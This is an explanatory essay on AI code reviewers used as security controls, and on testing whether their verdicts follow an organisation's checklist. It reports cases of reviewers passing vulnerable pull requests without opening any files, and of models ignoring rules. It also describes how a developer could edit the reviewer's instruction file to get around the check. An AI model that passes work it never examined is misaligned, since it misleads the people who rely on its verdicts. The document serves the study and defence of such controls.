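# AI-assisted security review as a control: do language-model reviewers apply the checklist they are given?

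## What an AI security review is, and what makes it a control

In an AI-assisted security review, a language model examines source code for security problems, most often when a developer proposes a change. The model, here called the reviewer, may work from the text of the change alone or as an agent with tools that let it open other files. An organisation can also give the reviewer a checklist of the organisation's own security requirements and ask it to judge the change against them.

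*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes Airbnb's AI reviewer and gives two reasons for having one. Developers who work with AI assistants produce more code than people can comfortably review by hand, and conventional scanners find only the patterns programmed into them. A flaw that depends on who should have access to what, or on how two services interact, often matches no fixed pattern.

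When an organisation relies on such a review, it matters whether the verdicts come from the checklist. A language model learns a good deal about security in training, and it could use that knowledge to reach sensible verdicts without applying the checklist.

### One review from start to finish

Suppose a developer at a payment service adds a page where customers can track a refund. The developer submits the work as a pull request, which is a request to merge edits into the main code. The edits appear as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed and a little of the surrounding code. Opening the pull request starts the review. A script then builds a prompt from the diff, the review instructions, and either the checklist or directions for finding it.

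The Airbnb system's prompt limits the reviewer to problems that the pull request introduces. Older code counts only if the change calls, extends, enables or rewires something demonstrably insecure. The prompt also lists kinds of finding to leave out and includes a strong instruction to miss a theoretical issue rather than report noise. The reviewer works in a loop of up to 60 turns, with three tools that read a file, list a directory and search file names by pattern.

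For the refund page, the reviewer might open the function that looks up the refund, the module that handles log-ins, and the logging helper that the new code calls. If the new code logs a hash of the customer number (a fixed-length value computed from the number that can't be directly reversed), the reviewer can report this as a finding, which is a specific problem and its location. Airbnb's findings use SARIF, a structured format for the results of code analysis. Each finding includes a file path, a line range, the code in question, a description, steps for fixing the problem, and a severity of high, medium or low. The prompt sets a minimum of 0.7 for the reviewer's stated confidence, and findings below it are not reported.

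The verdict is the decision on the whole change, such as pass or fail. An organisation may ask the reviewer for a verdict or compute one from the findings, for instance by failing any change with a high-severity finding. The reviewer may also write a justification, which gives its reasons for the verdict or for a finding. If the organisation has made the review a condition of merging, a fail blocks the pull request until the developer fixes the problem or someone with authority overrides the verdict. If the change passes, the refund page can move on towards release to customers.

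An AI reviewer can pass a pull request without opening a single file. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri gave three models the same prompt, and one of them, Opus 4.7, made no tool calls and returned no findings on 12 of 40 pull requests that had each introduced a real vulnerability. These cases clustered among small diffs, such as one-line parameter changes and new feature flags. A merge gate that checks only for findings would have let all 12 through.

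### What makes it a control

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *security controls* as the safeguards or countermeasures that an organisation prescribes to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. For AI reviewers, a narrower definition is more useful, in which a control is a measure that an organisation relies on to reduce a stated risk and can show to work. Many helpful tools do not meet this definition. An AI reviewer whose comments developers sometimes act on may well improve the code, but it is not a control if nobody relies on it to stop a particular kind of flaw, and nobody then has to prove that it does so.

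The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires companies that handle payment cards to separate roles so that only reviewed and approved changes reach production. The text of the standard on the reference site WithPCI allows manual review, automated review or both. Its stated objective for manual review is a process that nobody can bypass and that is effective at discovering vulnerabilities. There seems to be no good reason to expect less of an automated reviewer.

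Financial auditing has a well-developed account of how to show that a control works. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its standard for auditing internal controls, *AS 2201*, separates two properties. A control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when operated as prescribed by competent people with the necessary authority. It has operating effectiveness if it actually operates as designed and the person operating it has that authority and competence.

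In the payment service, the control's design covers whether the checklist contains the right rules, whether every change goes through the review, and whether a fail stops the merge. An auditor can settle much of this by reading the checklist and the repository settings. The control's operation is what the reviewer does with each change. A missing rule against customer numbers in logs would be a design deficiency. If the rule is there and the reviewer still passes the refund page, the deficiency is in operation, and an auditor can't find it by reading the checklist.

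Auditors test controls in four ways, which the PCAOB ranks by the evidence they ordinarily yield, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and reperformance. Inquiry alone never provides sufficient evidence. The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, defines reperformance as the independent execution of procedures or controls that company personnel originally performed. This definition assumes a human operator, but the same method applies to an AI reviewer. An auditor draws a sample of changes the AI reviewer has already judged, applies the checklist to each one without looking at the reviewer's answer, and compares the verdicts.

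The ranking matters more for an AI reviewer than for a person because an AI can produce documents so easily. In one PCI DSS testing procedure, the assessor picks recent changes and traces each back to its change-control records. An AI reviewer can leave a flawless record for every change, with a verdict and a paragraph of reasons, whether or not the checklist influenced the review. Inspecting those records would confirm that a review took place, but catching the hashed customer number would take reperforming the review.

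Running the same model a second time is a poor substitute for this. If the reviewer passed the refund page because it treats hashed identifiers as safe, a second run will probably pass it too, which shows only that the mistake is stable. A year without a recorded breach at a payment service is also weak evidence that the reviewer works, since careful developers or good luck could explain it. The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly and does not let them infer its effectiveness from an absence of errors elsewhere.

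Under *AS 2201*, an individual control can count as effective despite some deviations, so the reviewer does not have to be perfect. How often it can acceptably miss a violation is a separate question from whether it applies the organisation's rules at all.

*AS 2201* allows a shortcut, called benchmarking, for fully automated controls. If an auditor has tested such a control once and can verify that it has not changed, the auditor may rely on the earlier result for a time without repeating the tests. The auditor must also consider the files and data that the control depends on; the standard's example is a program that calculates interest from a rate table. In an AI review, the checklist corresponds to the rate table, but the rest of the analogy is weak. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri identified their models by provider names that did not refer to dated versions, so the provider could have changed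 a model without changing its name. They also warn that the same model and prompt can give different results from run to run.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) treats AI as a tool that can help an assessor analyze data and review documents, and leaves the critical judgments to the human lead assessor. So a model may review the code, but in a PCI assessment a qualified person still has to decide whether that review meets the standard.

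### General standards and house rules

Much of what a security reviewer looks for is public knowledge. The OWASP Top Ten, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, lists the main risks to web applications, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of software flaw. Here, "general standards" means guidance of this kind, which a model can learn in training. Formal rules also refer to it. PCI DSS 4.0 cites the OWASP list several times as a reference model, according to SC Media, and Stanford University IT's *custom application code change reviews policy* gives OWASP guidance as an example of the secure coding guidelines that code should follow.

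A house rule is an item on an organisation's checklist that general standards do not contain, or that is stricter or more lenient than they are. Some house rules concern private code. If a company has never published that it requires its own library for a certain job, a model cannot have learned this in training. Other house rules concern private decisions about data. All three models in the Airbnb study consistently missed flaws that depended on which fields the company classed as internal-only, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri observe that nobody can infer such a classification from the structure of the code alone.

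SOC 2, a public framework for auditing service providers, states objectives and leaves each company and its auditor to settle the technical measures. It therefore has no canonical checklist, as the compliance firm Vanta points out in *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026). Vanta had three Claude models write code for four tasks, once from a neutral request and once with an added sentence naming SOC 2, and scored the results against its own list of technical controls. The added sentence raised conformance from 47–88% to 86–100%. But some controls, such as hooks for multi-factor authentication and rules for closing accounts, still tended to be missing unless the prompt named them individually. The study tested writing code rather than reviewing it, and used one vendor's models with one attempt per condition, so it suggests only that naming a standard can lead a model to meet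 much of it and that some requirements need to be spelled out.

### The example checklist

The invented payment service gives its reviewer six rules.

- **C1.** Database queries use parameters. The program sends the query and the user's input separately, so that input cannot turn into part of the command.
- **C2.** Passwords, access keys and other secrets stay out of the code.
- **C3.** Authorisation comes from the session, not the request. The server decides whose refund to show from the logged-in session, and never from an account number that the browser supplies.
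- **C4.** Outbound calls to other systems go through the company's internal wrapper, a small library that restricts destinations and records each call.
- **C5.** Customer identifiers never appear in logs, even hashed.
- **C6.** MD5 is allowed for cache keys.

C1 to C3 closely match general standards. C4 is not in them because the wrapper exists only inside the company. C5 is stricter than common advice, which accepts hashing identifiers as a reasonable way to keep personal data out of logs. The company has a reason to be stricter, since an eight-digit customer number has only 100 million possible values. Anyone who has the log and knows the hash function can hash them all and look for matches, unless the hash also uses a secret key.

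C6, by contrast, allows one use of MD5, an old hash function that general guidance rejects for security purposes because attackers can construct two inputs with the same hash. The payment service uses MD5 only to label entries in a temporary store of its own data. Its team judges that nobody gains from such a collision there and does not want the review to block changes over it.

### Two hypotheses about the reviewer

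A reviewer that has all six rules and returns plausible verdicts may be applying the checklist, or it may be falling back on general standards, in which case the checklist has little effect. The table shows the verdict each hypothesis predicts for six test changes that are otherwise faultless.

| Test change | If the reviewer applies the checklist | If it falls back on general standards |
|---|---|---|
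| C1: builds a query by pasting in user input | Fail | Fail |
| C2: contains an access key | Fail | Fail |
| C3: trusts an account number in the request | Fail | Fail |
| C4: calls a partner's server directly, bypassing the wrapper | Fail | Pass |
| C5: logs a hashed customer number | Fail | Pass |
| C6: uses MD5 for a cache key | Pass | Fail |

The top three rows are identical across the two columns, and so no result on them can favour either hypothesis. Bayes' rule makes the point exactly:

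posterior odds = prior odds × P(verdict | applies the checklist) ÷ P(verdict | falls back on general standards)

When a verdict is equally likely under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A hundred correct fails on C1 to C3 are good evidence that the reviewer can spot injection flaws and leaked keys, but they don't change the odds that it applies the checklist. On C4, if a reviewer that applies the checklist would fail the direct call 80% of the time, and one that falls back would fail it 10% of the time (both figures are made up), a single fail multiplies those odds by eight.

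An overall score can hide this. Suppose a test set contains 100 violations, 80 of C1 to C3 and 20 of C4 and C5. A reviewer that ignored the checklist but knew its general standards perfectly would catch 80 of them. A manager who saw only the total could think the reviewer follows the rules and occasionally slips, when the review provides no control for C4 and C5.

C6 is included for another reason, which is to catch a reviewer that fails every change. Such a reviewer would get C4 and C5 right without reading either, but it would get C6 wrong.

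Real reviewers will be less consistent than this. One might apply C4, which does not conflict with what it learned, but override C6, which does. The right-hand column is also a prediction of what a model would do based on general standards, and it could be wrong. Even without the checklist, a model may object to hashed identifiers on privacy grounds, recognise that MD5 is harmless in a cache, or pick up the wrapper convention from neighbouring files. A tester can check any particular model by removing the item from the checklist and seeing whether the verdict changes.

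## Getting the checklist to the reviewer

Removing C5 from the checklist can change a verdict only if C5 was in the model's context. The context consists of the model's instructions, the user's message and the results of any tool calls so far. A checklist stored in the repository is not in the context until a script or a tool call adds it.

No published experiment appears to have varied how a checklist reaches a security reviewer and measured the effect on the reviewer's verdicts. The closest evidence comes from agents that write code under a project's rules and from models that follow long lists of simple writing instructions, so applying those results to reviewers is an inference.

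### Inlining

Inlining means placing the full text of the checklist in the prompt. In the payment service, the script that builds the prompt would copy all six rules in alongside the diff. The reviewer then has C5 from the first turn and doesn't have to decide whether to look for it.

This can still go wrong. The script might copy an old version of the file, or the finished prompt might exceed the model's input limit, in which case some software cuts off the end. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models with inputs of at most 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and this cut removed the user's request from 618 of 12,672 prompts. If a review prompt puts the checklist last, the same cut would remove rules instead.

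Inlining also uses more tokens, because an agent's software usually resends the whole prompt on every turn. In agent tests by Wang and colleagues, keeping a file of project instructions in the prompt raised the tokens used per task by 50% on average, though six short rules would add much less.

### Files, skills and retrieved passages

The simplest alternative is to give the reviewer a file path and tell it to read the checklist there. The rules then enter the context only if the reviewer makes a tool call that returns the text. If Airbnb had kept a checklist in a separate file, the 12 reviews in which Opus 4.7 opened nothing would have run without it, unless an explicit instruction had prompted the model to open the file.

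A prompt can also give the checklist's web address. *Code Review That Scales*, a guide to a public review checklist with 273 rows, suggests prompts that tell a coding agent to read the checklist from its website. These prompts would fail with Copilot code review, GitHub's AI reviewer. GitHub says the reviewer does not support following external links, and recommends copying the content into an instruction file instead.

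A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. Its main file, SKILL.md, begins with a name and a short description. The agent's software puts these in the context at the start, but adds the body only if the agent chooses the skill or a user calls it by name. The description therefore has to make clear when the skill is relevant. If the payment service's checklist is described as a "customer data policy", a reviewer looking at a change to a web page may never open it.

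With retrieved passages, software searches a larger collection of documents for text that seems relevant to the diff and adds the best matches to the prompt. This makes sense for a policy manual that is too big to inline, but there is no good reason to use it for six rules, because the search can miss a rule that applies. For example, a line of code that passes `sha256(cust_no)` to an audit function has few words in common with C5, "Customer identifiers never appear in logs", so the search might return only C1 and C3. The reviewer would then have no sign that a rule was missing.

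### Custom-instruction files in review products

Many coding and review products automatically load instruction files with particular names. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) calls these agent context files and describes them as guidelines, constraints and conventions that remain active across sessions. Using them is close to inlining, except that the vendor's software controls what is loaded and where it goes.

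Copilot code review accepts a file of repository-wide instructions, files that apply only to certain paths, and, since June 2026, an AGENTS.md file at the root of the repository. It used to read only the first 4,000 characters of the first two kinds, so at 150 characters per item it would have dropped everything after about the 26th. GitHub removed that limit in June (GitHub, 2026), but it still recommends a maximum of about 1,000 lines per file and warns that the reviewer may overlook instructions in very long ones. A gradual loss of attention to later rules is harder to notice than a hard limit, which is easy to test for.

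Path settings can also keep a rule from reaching the reviewer. When GitHub introduced path-specific files for reviews in its *Copilot code review* announcement (2025), it warned that the product ignores any such file without an `applyTo` line naming the paths it covers. If C5 is in a file that applies to `src/payments/` and the refund page is in `src/web/`, the reviewer won't get the rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has path-specific rules. According to *Cortex* (2026), these enter the context when the agent reads a matching file or when the request names one with an @-mention, so a reviewer that works only from the text of a diff may not get them.

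A more serious problem for a control is that the developer under review may be able to edit the file. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) changed Copilot code review to take its instructions from the pull request's own branch instead of the branch it would merge into. This lets a team test new instructions before merging them, but a developer could also delete C5 in the same pull request that adds the hashed customer number to the logs. An organisation that uses this product as a control should require separate approval for changes to the instruction files.

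Other products come with their own checklists. Trail of Bits' *C/C++ Security Review*, a skill from a security firm, gives each of several agents a portion of the code and a set of questions about it. It splits functions longer than 150 lines and by default aims for 1,500 lines per agent. Its documented settings cover matters such as the threat model and scope, but include no field for an organisation's own rules. A company could put its rules in a CLAUDE.md file, but it would have to check that they reach the agents doing the review. The skill that accompanies *Code Review That Scales* selects checklist items by project tier. It checks the repository's history for credentials only in the upper tiers, so a small tool with a powerful credential would not get that check unless someone added it.

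A rule can also reach the reviewer but conflict with the vendor's instructions. GitHub doesn't support custom instructions that change the format of review comments or block a merge until developers address the comments, so the payment service would have to enforce its merge gate elsewhere. Other conflicts can be less obvious. A built-in instruction to avoid theoretical issues, like the one in Airbnb's prompt, could lead a reviewer not to report a hashed identifier because nobody has yet shown an attack.

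*One Skill Takes Over* (2026) tested what happens when a model has two skills for the same job. In one example, the model followed all six rules of one skill and only the shared rule of the other, regardless of which loaded first. The rules it dropped included some that didn't conflict with any other rule. When the researchers merged the skills into one file, the model followed both. A vendor's built-in review instructions could displace a customer's checklist in a similar way, although the experiment didn't test this. Customers usually can't merge their rules into a vendor's prompt.

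### Always present or loaded on demand

How often agents open their instructions varies widely between studies. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) gave agents tasks from open-source projects and recorded whether they looked at the projects' rules for AI contributions. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) compared agents that had to find and fetch a project's policies with agents that had all the policies in one local file. *mimeo* (2026) made skills from the public work of AI researchers. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested a skill containing its own documentation in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*.

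| Source | What the agent could open | Runs in which it did |
|---|---|---|
| *A First Look* | Rule files, apart from an AGENTS.md that loads automatically | 3.5% |
| *mimeo* | A skill based on one researcher's work | 5 of 16 |
| Vercel (vendor's test) | A documentation skill | 44% |
| Vercel (vendor's test) | The same skill, with an instruction to use it | Over 95% |
| Wang and colleagues | A project skill, for two agents | 88% and 89% |
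| *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* | One local file with every policy | 91.6% |

The tasks and models differ, so the rows don't measure the effect of presentation alone. Still, Vercel's two rows use the same skill, and an explicit instruction more than doubled its use. Even if a checklist is in the repository, a reviewer may not find it.

An agent that opens a file may not receive its text. When agents in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* had to fetch policies themselves, more than half of their attempts returned no policy text. Some attempts hit a limit on tool output length, and others failed on characters outside the basic English set.

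Wang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of the two kinds of delivery. They collected real cases in which a maintainer had added a rule to a skill, such as a command to run or a file to read. They gave four agents 80 tasks that needed the new rules, with either the old or the new version of the skill. When the skill's text was in the prompt, the new version raised the rate at which agents took the required action by 23 percentage points on average. When the agents had to open the skill themselves, the gain was 12 points, about half as large. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio was 28% to 75%.

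Results varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 19 points under both arrangements, while the three open models kept only about 38% of their gain. Part of the loss came from the test software, which showed only the first and last 2,000 characters of a file. The new rule was visible in only 69% of Sonnet's reads and 71% of those by Qwen 3.5-27B, one of the open models. Software that shows whole files would probably produce better results. C5 is a prohibition, and the experiment included few of these because its automatic checks couldn't grade them reliably.

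In Vercel's own tests, agents passed 53% of tasks both without the documentation and with the skill. Telling them to use the skill raised the pass rate to 79%, and an AGENTS.md file raised it to 100%. The file held an 8-kilobyte index of the documentation and an instruction to consult it before relying on training, so agents still had to open the documents themselves. The result supports keeping a prominent pointer in the context, but these tests didn't cover putting the full documentation there.

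*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no such advantage. Khatri gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex real programming tasks with no project instructions, with instructions always in the prompt, or with a set of files to open on demand. Over 288 runs, Claude Code passed 53%, 56% and 56% of the time, in that order, and Codex passed 59%, 57% and 53%. The study was too small to rule out modest effects.

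These results may differ because the agents needed to know different things. Vercel tested programming interfaces that were absent from the models' training data. In Khatri's tasks, agents failed mostly because they wrote faulty code, which no instruction file would have fixed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) also found that agents generally followed such files without solving significantly more tasks. A house rule like C4 resembles Vercel's case, while for C1 the method of delivery may make little difference.

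### Long checklists and long prompts

Inlining may remove the problem of finding the checklist, but inlining everything could backfire, because a model may be less likely to follow every rule as the number of rules grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint, tested five models on short essays with 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, such as words to include or avoid, and used a program to check each rule. Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, none of its essays satisfied every rule, and no other model exceeded 2%.

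A model can follow most of its rules and still write few perfect essays. If it follows each of *N* rules independently with probability *p*, it follows all of them with probability *p*^*N*. Sonnet's 24% at 40 rules corresponds to a *p* of about 0.965. With the same *p* at 80 rules, about 6% of essays would have been perfect, or roughly nine of the 160 that Sonnet wrote. None were, so its success on individual rules probably fell as well. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) also found that models followed single instructions fairly well but satisfied all of them less often as the number grew.

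Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to measure how many rules a model can follow at once. His test asks a model to replace certain words with others in a meaningless text, so that each rule is equally simple and a program can check every replacement. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy. When every word needed replacing, the figure fell to 18 or 19.

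These numbers can't be used to set a maximum length for a security checklist. An essay has to satisfy every rule at once, while a typical code change involves only a few checklist items, but recognising a customer identifier in unfamiliar code is harder than including a required word. GitHub suggests starting with 10 to 20 specific instructions, which seems sensible but is a vendor's advice, not a measured threshold.

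Kutomanov also reviews earlier work, including IFScale, a test that asks models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of them, and at high counts most errors were omissions. If a reviewer skips a checklist item, its findings won't show the omission, and the change may pass. With 150 to 200 instructions, models were also more likely to miss those near the end of the list. Putting house rules first may therefore help, since models are more likely to apply general standards without a reminder.

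Rules also lose effect as the prompt gets longer. Wang and colleagues put their rules into contexts that resembled an agent's working session, with tool descriptions and earlier file reads. For four open models, about three fifths of a rule's effect remained at 15,000 tokens, and about two fifths at 40,000. A reviewer that opens several large source files could easily reach that length.

Eliav found much less decline in a test of recall. All five models answered questions about a fictional world almost perfectly when the text was up to 64,000 tokens long. But his questions named the thing to look up, and code that breaks a rule rarely uses the rule's wording. In NoLiMa, another test that Kutomanov describes, the question and the fact shared no words, so models had to find the fact through its meaning. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well as they had on short texts.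 Finding that C5 applies to `sha256(cust_no)` is more like NoLiMa's task than Eliav's, so a model's advertised context length is a poor guide to how well it will apply a checklist.

Repeating the rules can help. Kutomanov reports a test of long conversations in which restating every requirement at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points. An AI reviewer's script could likewise restate the checklist after the reviewer has opened its files and before it gives a verdict. Whether the rules should first appear in the system prompt or the user's message is less predictable, since Eliav found that the better position depended on the model.

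### Confirming delivery from logs

The best evidence of delivery is the exact text the software sent to the model. An organisation should save the assembled prompt after templates and length limits have taken effect, and search it for the full wording of each item, not just a label such as "C5" or the name of the checklist file. The request that produced the verdict matters most, because some agent software summarises or removes earlier messages during a long session.

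If the reviewer has to open the checklist, the log must also include what each tool call returned. A record that it opened `security-checklist.md` would not show whether the middle of the file was missing, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, or whether a download had failed, as in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*. The log should also identify the checklist version. A script can compare a hash of the delivered text with a hash of the approved checklist, which would detect the change if a pull request had removed C5.

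Good scores are a poor substitute for these records. In the *mimeo* test, the recorded events showed that 11 of 16 runs never loaded the skill. Yet the average coverage score was 0.979, compared with 0.957 when the text was always present, so the scores alone gave no reason to suspect that most runs had not loaded the skill.

Some hosted products don't show customers the assembled prompt. A team using one can add a harmless test rule to the end of the instruction file, such as one that flags an invented function name, and open a pull request that breaks the rule. If the reviewer reports the violation and cites the rule, at least that part of the file probably reached it. If it reports nothing, the rule may not have reached the reviewer, or the reviewer may have ignored it.

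A review's result should also reflect any failure to deliver the checklist. Trail of Bits' skill distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that never ran, and it treats missing coverage data as unmeasured. *Code Review That Scales* separates a pass from "unknown" and "not reviewed". The payment service's merge gate could likewise block a change unless the log shows that the reviewer had all six rules.

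If the service puts the checklist directly in the prompt and saves that prompt, it can confirm that the checklist was available to the reviewer. It can then rule out non-delivery as the reason if the refund page passes, but it can't tell from the saved prompt whether C5 caused the verdict if the page fails. A model may also not use a rule that is in its prompt. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Sonnet acted on such a rule 81% of the time and Qwen 3.5-27B did so 62% of the time.

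## Testing whether verdicts depend on the checklist

A security team can test whether C5 caused a verdict by having the reviewer judge the same change twice, once with C5 in the checklist and once without it. If, across many changes, the reviewer flags hashed customer numbers only when C5 is included, its verdicts depend on that item. Researchers have run similar tests on language models that grade reports, medical answers and citations, though apparently not on security reviewers. Much of the procedure below adapts their designs.

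### Building the test changes

For each item, the team prepares a set of changes, say 40, that each violate the item and have no other faults. It can invent them or adapt them from real vulnerabilities. It also prepares a twin for each change that complies with the item but is otherwise as similar as possible. If a C4 change calls a partner's server directly, its twin sends the same request through the wrapper. If a C5 change logs a hashed customer number, its twin logs a random request number.

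C6 needs a different kind of test because it permits some uses of MD5, and code can't violate a permission. Its test change uses MD5 for a cache key and should pass. The twin stores passwords as MD5 hashes and should fail whether or not C6 is in the checklist. A reviewer that passes both has read C6 as allowing MD5 everywhere.

Without twins, a reviewer could get a perfect score on violations by failing every change. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should change when an edit changes the right answer, and stay the same when an edit doesn't. They prove that a judge's score on one condition puts no limit on its score on the other, so they never report the first score without the second. A security team should likewise report scores on violations and twins together.

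The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the right verdict. Replacing `wrapper.post` with `requests.post` changes one word and creates a C4 violation, while renaming every variable in the file doesn't change the right verdict. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, people decided which edits changed the right answer, because using a model to decide would have meant testing a model against itself. At the payment service, two engineers who know the rules could label each change independently, before anyone sees the reviewer's verdict, and discard any change they disagree on.

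Some twins should look suspicious. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether model judges notice that an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. The test included decoys, in which a newer document had updated the cited one without replacing it. A judge that objected whenever a newer related document existed would catch the real errors but also flag the decoys. A decoy for C4 could use `requests.post` to contact a service on the same machine, which is not an outbound call to another system.

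If `security-checklist.md` is still in the repository or its history, a reviewer with file tools may read C4 in a run that should lack it, so the file should be removed from both. Neighbouring code that uses the wrapper can stay, since the production reviewer has access to it too. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* similarly rebuilt each project from scratch with only the commits up to the starting point, because an agent could otherwise have found the real fix in the version history. It also gave every run a throwaway copy.

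### Five arms and a placebo

The reviewer judges every change and every twin under five arms and a placebo, which differ only in the checklist.

| Arm | Checklist | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | None | To find what the reviewer flags from general standards and the code alone |
| File reference | A path to a file with all six rules | To measure performance when the reviewer has to fetch the rules |
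| Inlined | All six rules in the prompt | To measure performance when the rules are certain to arrive |
| Item removed | Inlined, without the tested rule | To provide the baseline for the checklist effect |
| Item reversed | Inlined, with the tested rule's meaning reversed | To separate following a rule from reacting to its topic |
| Placebo | An irrelevant list of equal length, inlined | To measure the effect of having any checklist at all |

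The no-checklist and item-removed arms can give different results, even though both lack the tested item. If C1 is missing from an otherwise full list, the reviewer may treat the list as complete and pass an injection flaw that it would have reported with no checklist. Shah and colleagues found a similar effect when they deleted entries from a record of replaced documents. All four judges caught fewer of the affected errors with the incomplete record than with no record.

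Removing one item can also change verdicts on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one whose verdict on an item does not depend on which other items are in the prompt, and warns that a judge that assesses all items together may not behave this way. The team can check for this by reviewing some C5 changes with C4 removed. It can also replace C4 with an irrelevant rule of similar length, such as one about date formats, to preserve the list's length and numbering.

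The reversed arm follows *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026), which reversed the criterion in a set of medical grading tasks and kept the conversation and the answer fixed. A reversed C4 could read "Outbound calls to other systems go directly to their destination, never through the internal wrapper." Under this rule, the direct call should pass and its twin should fail. Because the reversed rule uses almost the same words as the original, a reviewer that is just more likely to fail code when a checklist mentions outbound calls will give the same verdicts under both.

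Reversals need careful wording. "Hashed customer identifiers may appear in logs" changes the correct verdict only for the C5 violation, while "Every log entry must include the hashed customer number" also changes it for the twin. Bagaria and colleagues inspected their reversed criteria by hand. When they reversed the answer instead of the criteria, they also checked which way verdicts moved, and counted unchanged verdicts separately from those that moved the wrong way. A team should do the same, and should keep reversed checklists out of the production repository.

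The placebo tests whether any list makes the reviewer stricter or more thorough. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of models repairing their own code, pairs each informative prompt with one that has the same structure but no content relevant to the task. At the payment service, the placebo might be six firmly worded rules about button labels and date formats. If the reviewer flags 5% of C4 changes without a checklist, 5% with the placebo and 70% with the real list, the gain doesn't come from merely having a list. Several placebos are better than one, because a single placebo could have an unusual effect of its own. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) used a long generic prompt and five paraphrases of it to separate the effect of a prompt's length from that of its guidance.

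### Repeat runs

The team should run at least the inlined and item-removed arms twice, unchanged, to measure how much verdicts vary from run to run. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) used a repeated pass this way when testing whether the numbering of a grading scale affects model judges. Agreement between identical passes ranged from 0.643 to 0.977, so the correction for run-to-run variation was sometimes large.

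If a reviewer has a 92% chance of flagging any C1 change, whatever the checklist contains, two identical runs will disagree on about 15% of the changes, or six out of 40. Anyone who counted changed verdicts after removing C1 could mistake those six for an effect of the rule. Comparing flag rates is safer because random changes in verdict go in both directions and tend to cancel, although they still make the estimate less precise.

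Running the reviewer five times on each of 40 changes still gives a sample of only 40 changes, and a reviewer that doesn't recognise an unusual network library may miss it all five times. The simplest approach is to use the first run on each change for the main comparison and the later runs to estimate noise. A majority vote over several runs would be misleading if the production system reviews each change only once.

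A few precautions cost little:

- Start every review in a fresh session with a neutral branch name, since `c4-violation-12` gives the answer away. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, who had models grade reports on the security of simulated cloud systems, never put two versions of a report in the same batch, so the judge couldn't compare them.
- Mix the arms in random order, because the provider may update the model during the test.
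- Decide in advance how to treat broken output. Shah and colleagues counted an unreadable reply as a miss on a faulty answer and as a false alarm on a correct one.
- Write down the expected result for each item and the main comparison before the first run. Shah and colleagues also did this, after a smaller pilot.

Six items, with 40 changes per item and a twin for each, give 480 changes. Reviewing them all under six arms takes 2,880 reviews, and running the inlined and item-removed arms a second time brings the total to 3,840. For a quicker first answer, a team could test only C4 under those two arms, which takes 160 reviews without repeats.

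### The checklist effect

The main result for each item is its checklist effect:

checklist effect = P(flag | item present) − P(flag | item removed)

Both probabilities refer to the same test changes, with the rest of the checklist inlined. If the reviewer applies the checklist, the effect should be positive for C4 and C5, because the reviewer would have little reason to object based on general standards alone.

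For C6, the effect should be negative. A reviewer may flag MD5 in a cache key out of habit, but should let the change pass when the checklist includes C6. If the flag rate falls from 60% to 10%, the effect is −50 percentage points, which is as good a result for the checklist as +50 would be for C5. Results for different items therefore shouldn't be averaged together. Effects of +65 points for C4 and −50 for C6 would average +7.5, making a responsive reviewer look as if the checklist barely affected its verdicts.

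The reviewer already flags nearly all injection flaws without C1, so including C1 should have almost no effect, even if the reviewer would obey any rule it received. A small effect therefore can't show that the reviewer ignores its checklist. The team would learn more by reversing C1, because the checklist would then conflict with general standards. But a reviewer that still rejects an injection flaw when the checklist demands one may be doing what the company would want.

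### A worked example

The following figures are invented. The payment service's test uses 40 violating changes for each checklist item. The reviewer flags 37 of the C1 changes when C1 is in the checklist and 36 when it is not, so the effect is 2.5 percentage points. It flags 28 of the C4 changes when C4 is in the checklist and 2 when it is not, so the effect is 70% − 5% = 65 percentage points.

Because the reviewer judges the same 40 changes both times, the team can also compare the verdicts pair by pair. For C4, the pairs are:

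| | Flagged without C4 | Not flagged without C4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged with C4** | 1 | 27 | 28 |
| **Not flagged with C4** | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| **Total** | 2 | 38 | 40 |

The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split this uneven if C4 made no difference. It excludes the twelve changes that got the same verdict both times, because they don't show which checklist produces more flags. Of the remaining 28, the reviewer flagged 27 only with C4 and one only without it. If C4 had no effect, each of the 28 would be equally likely to be flagged only with it or only without it.

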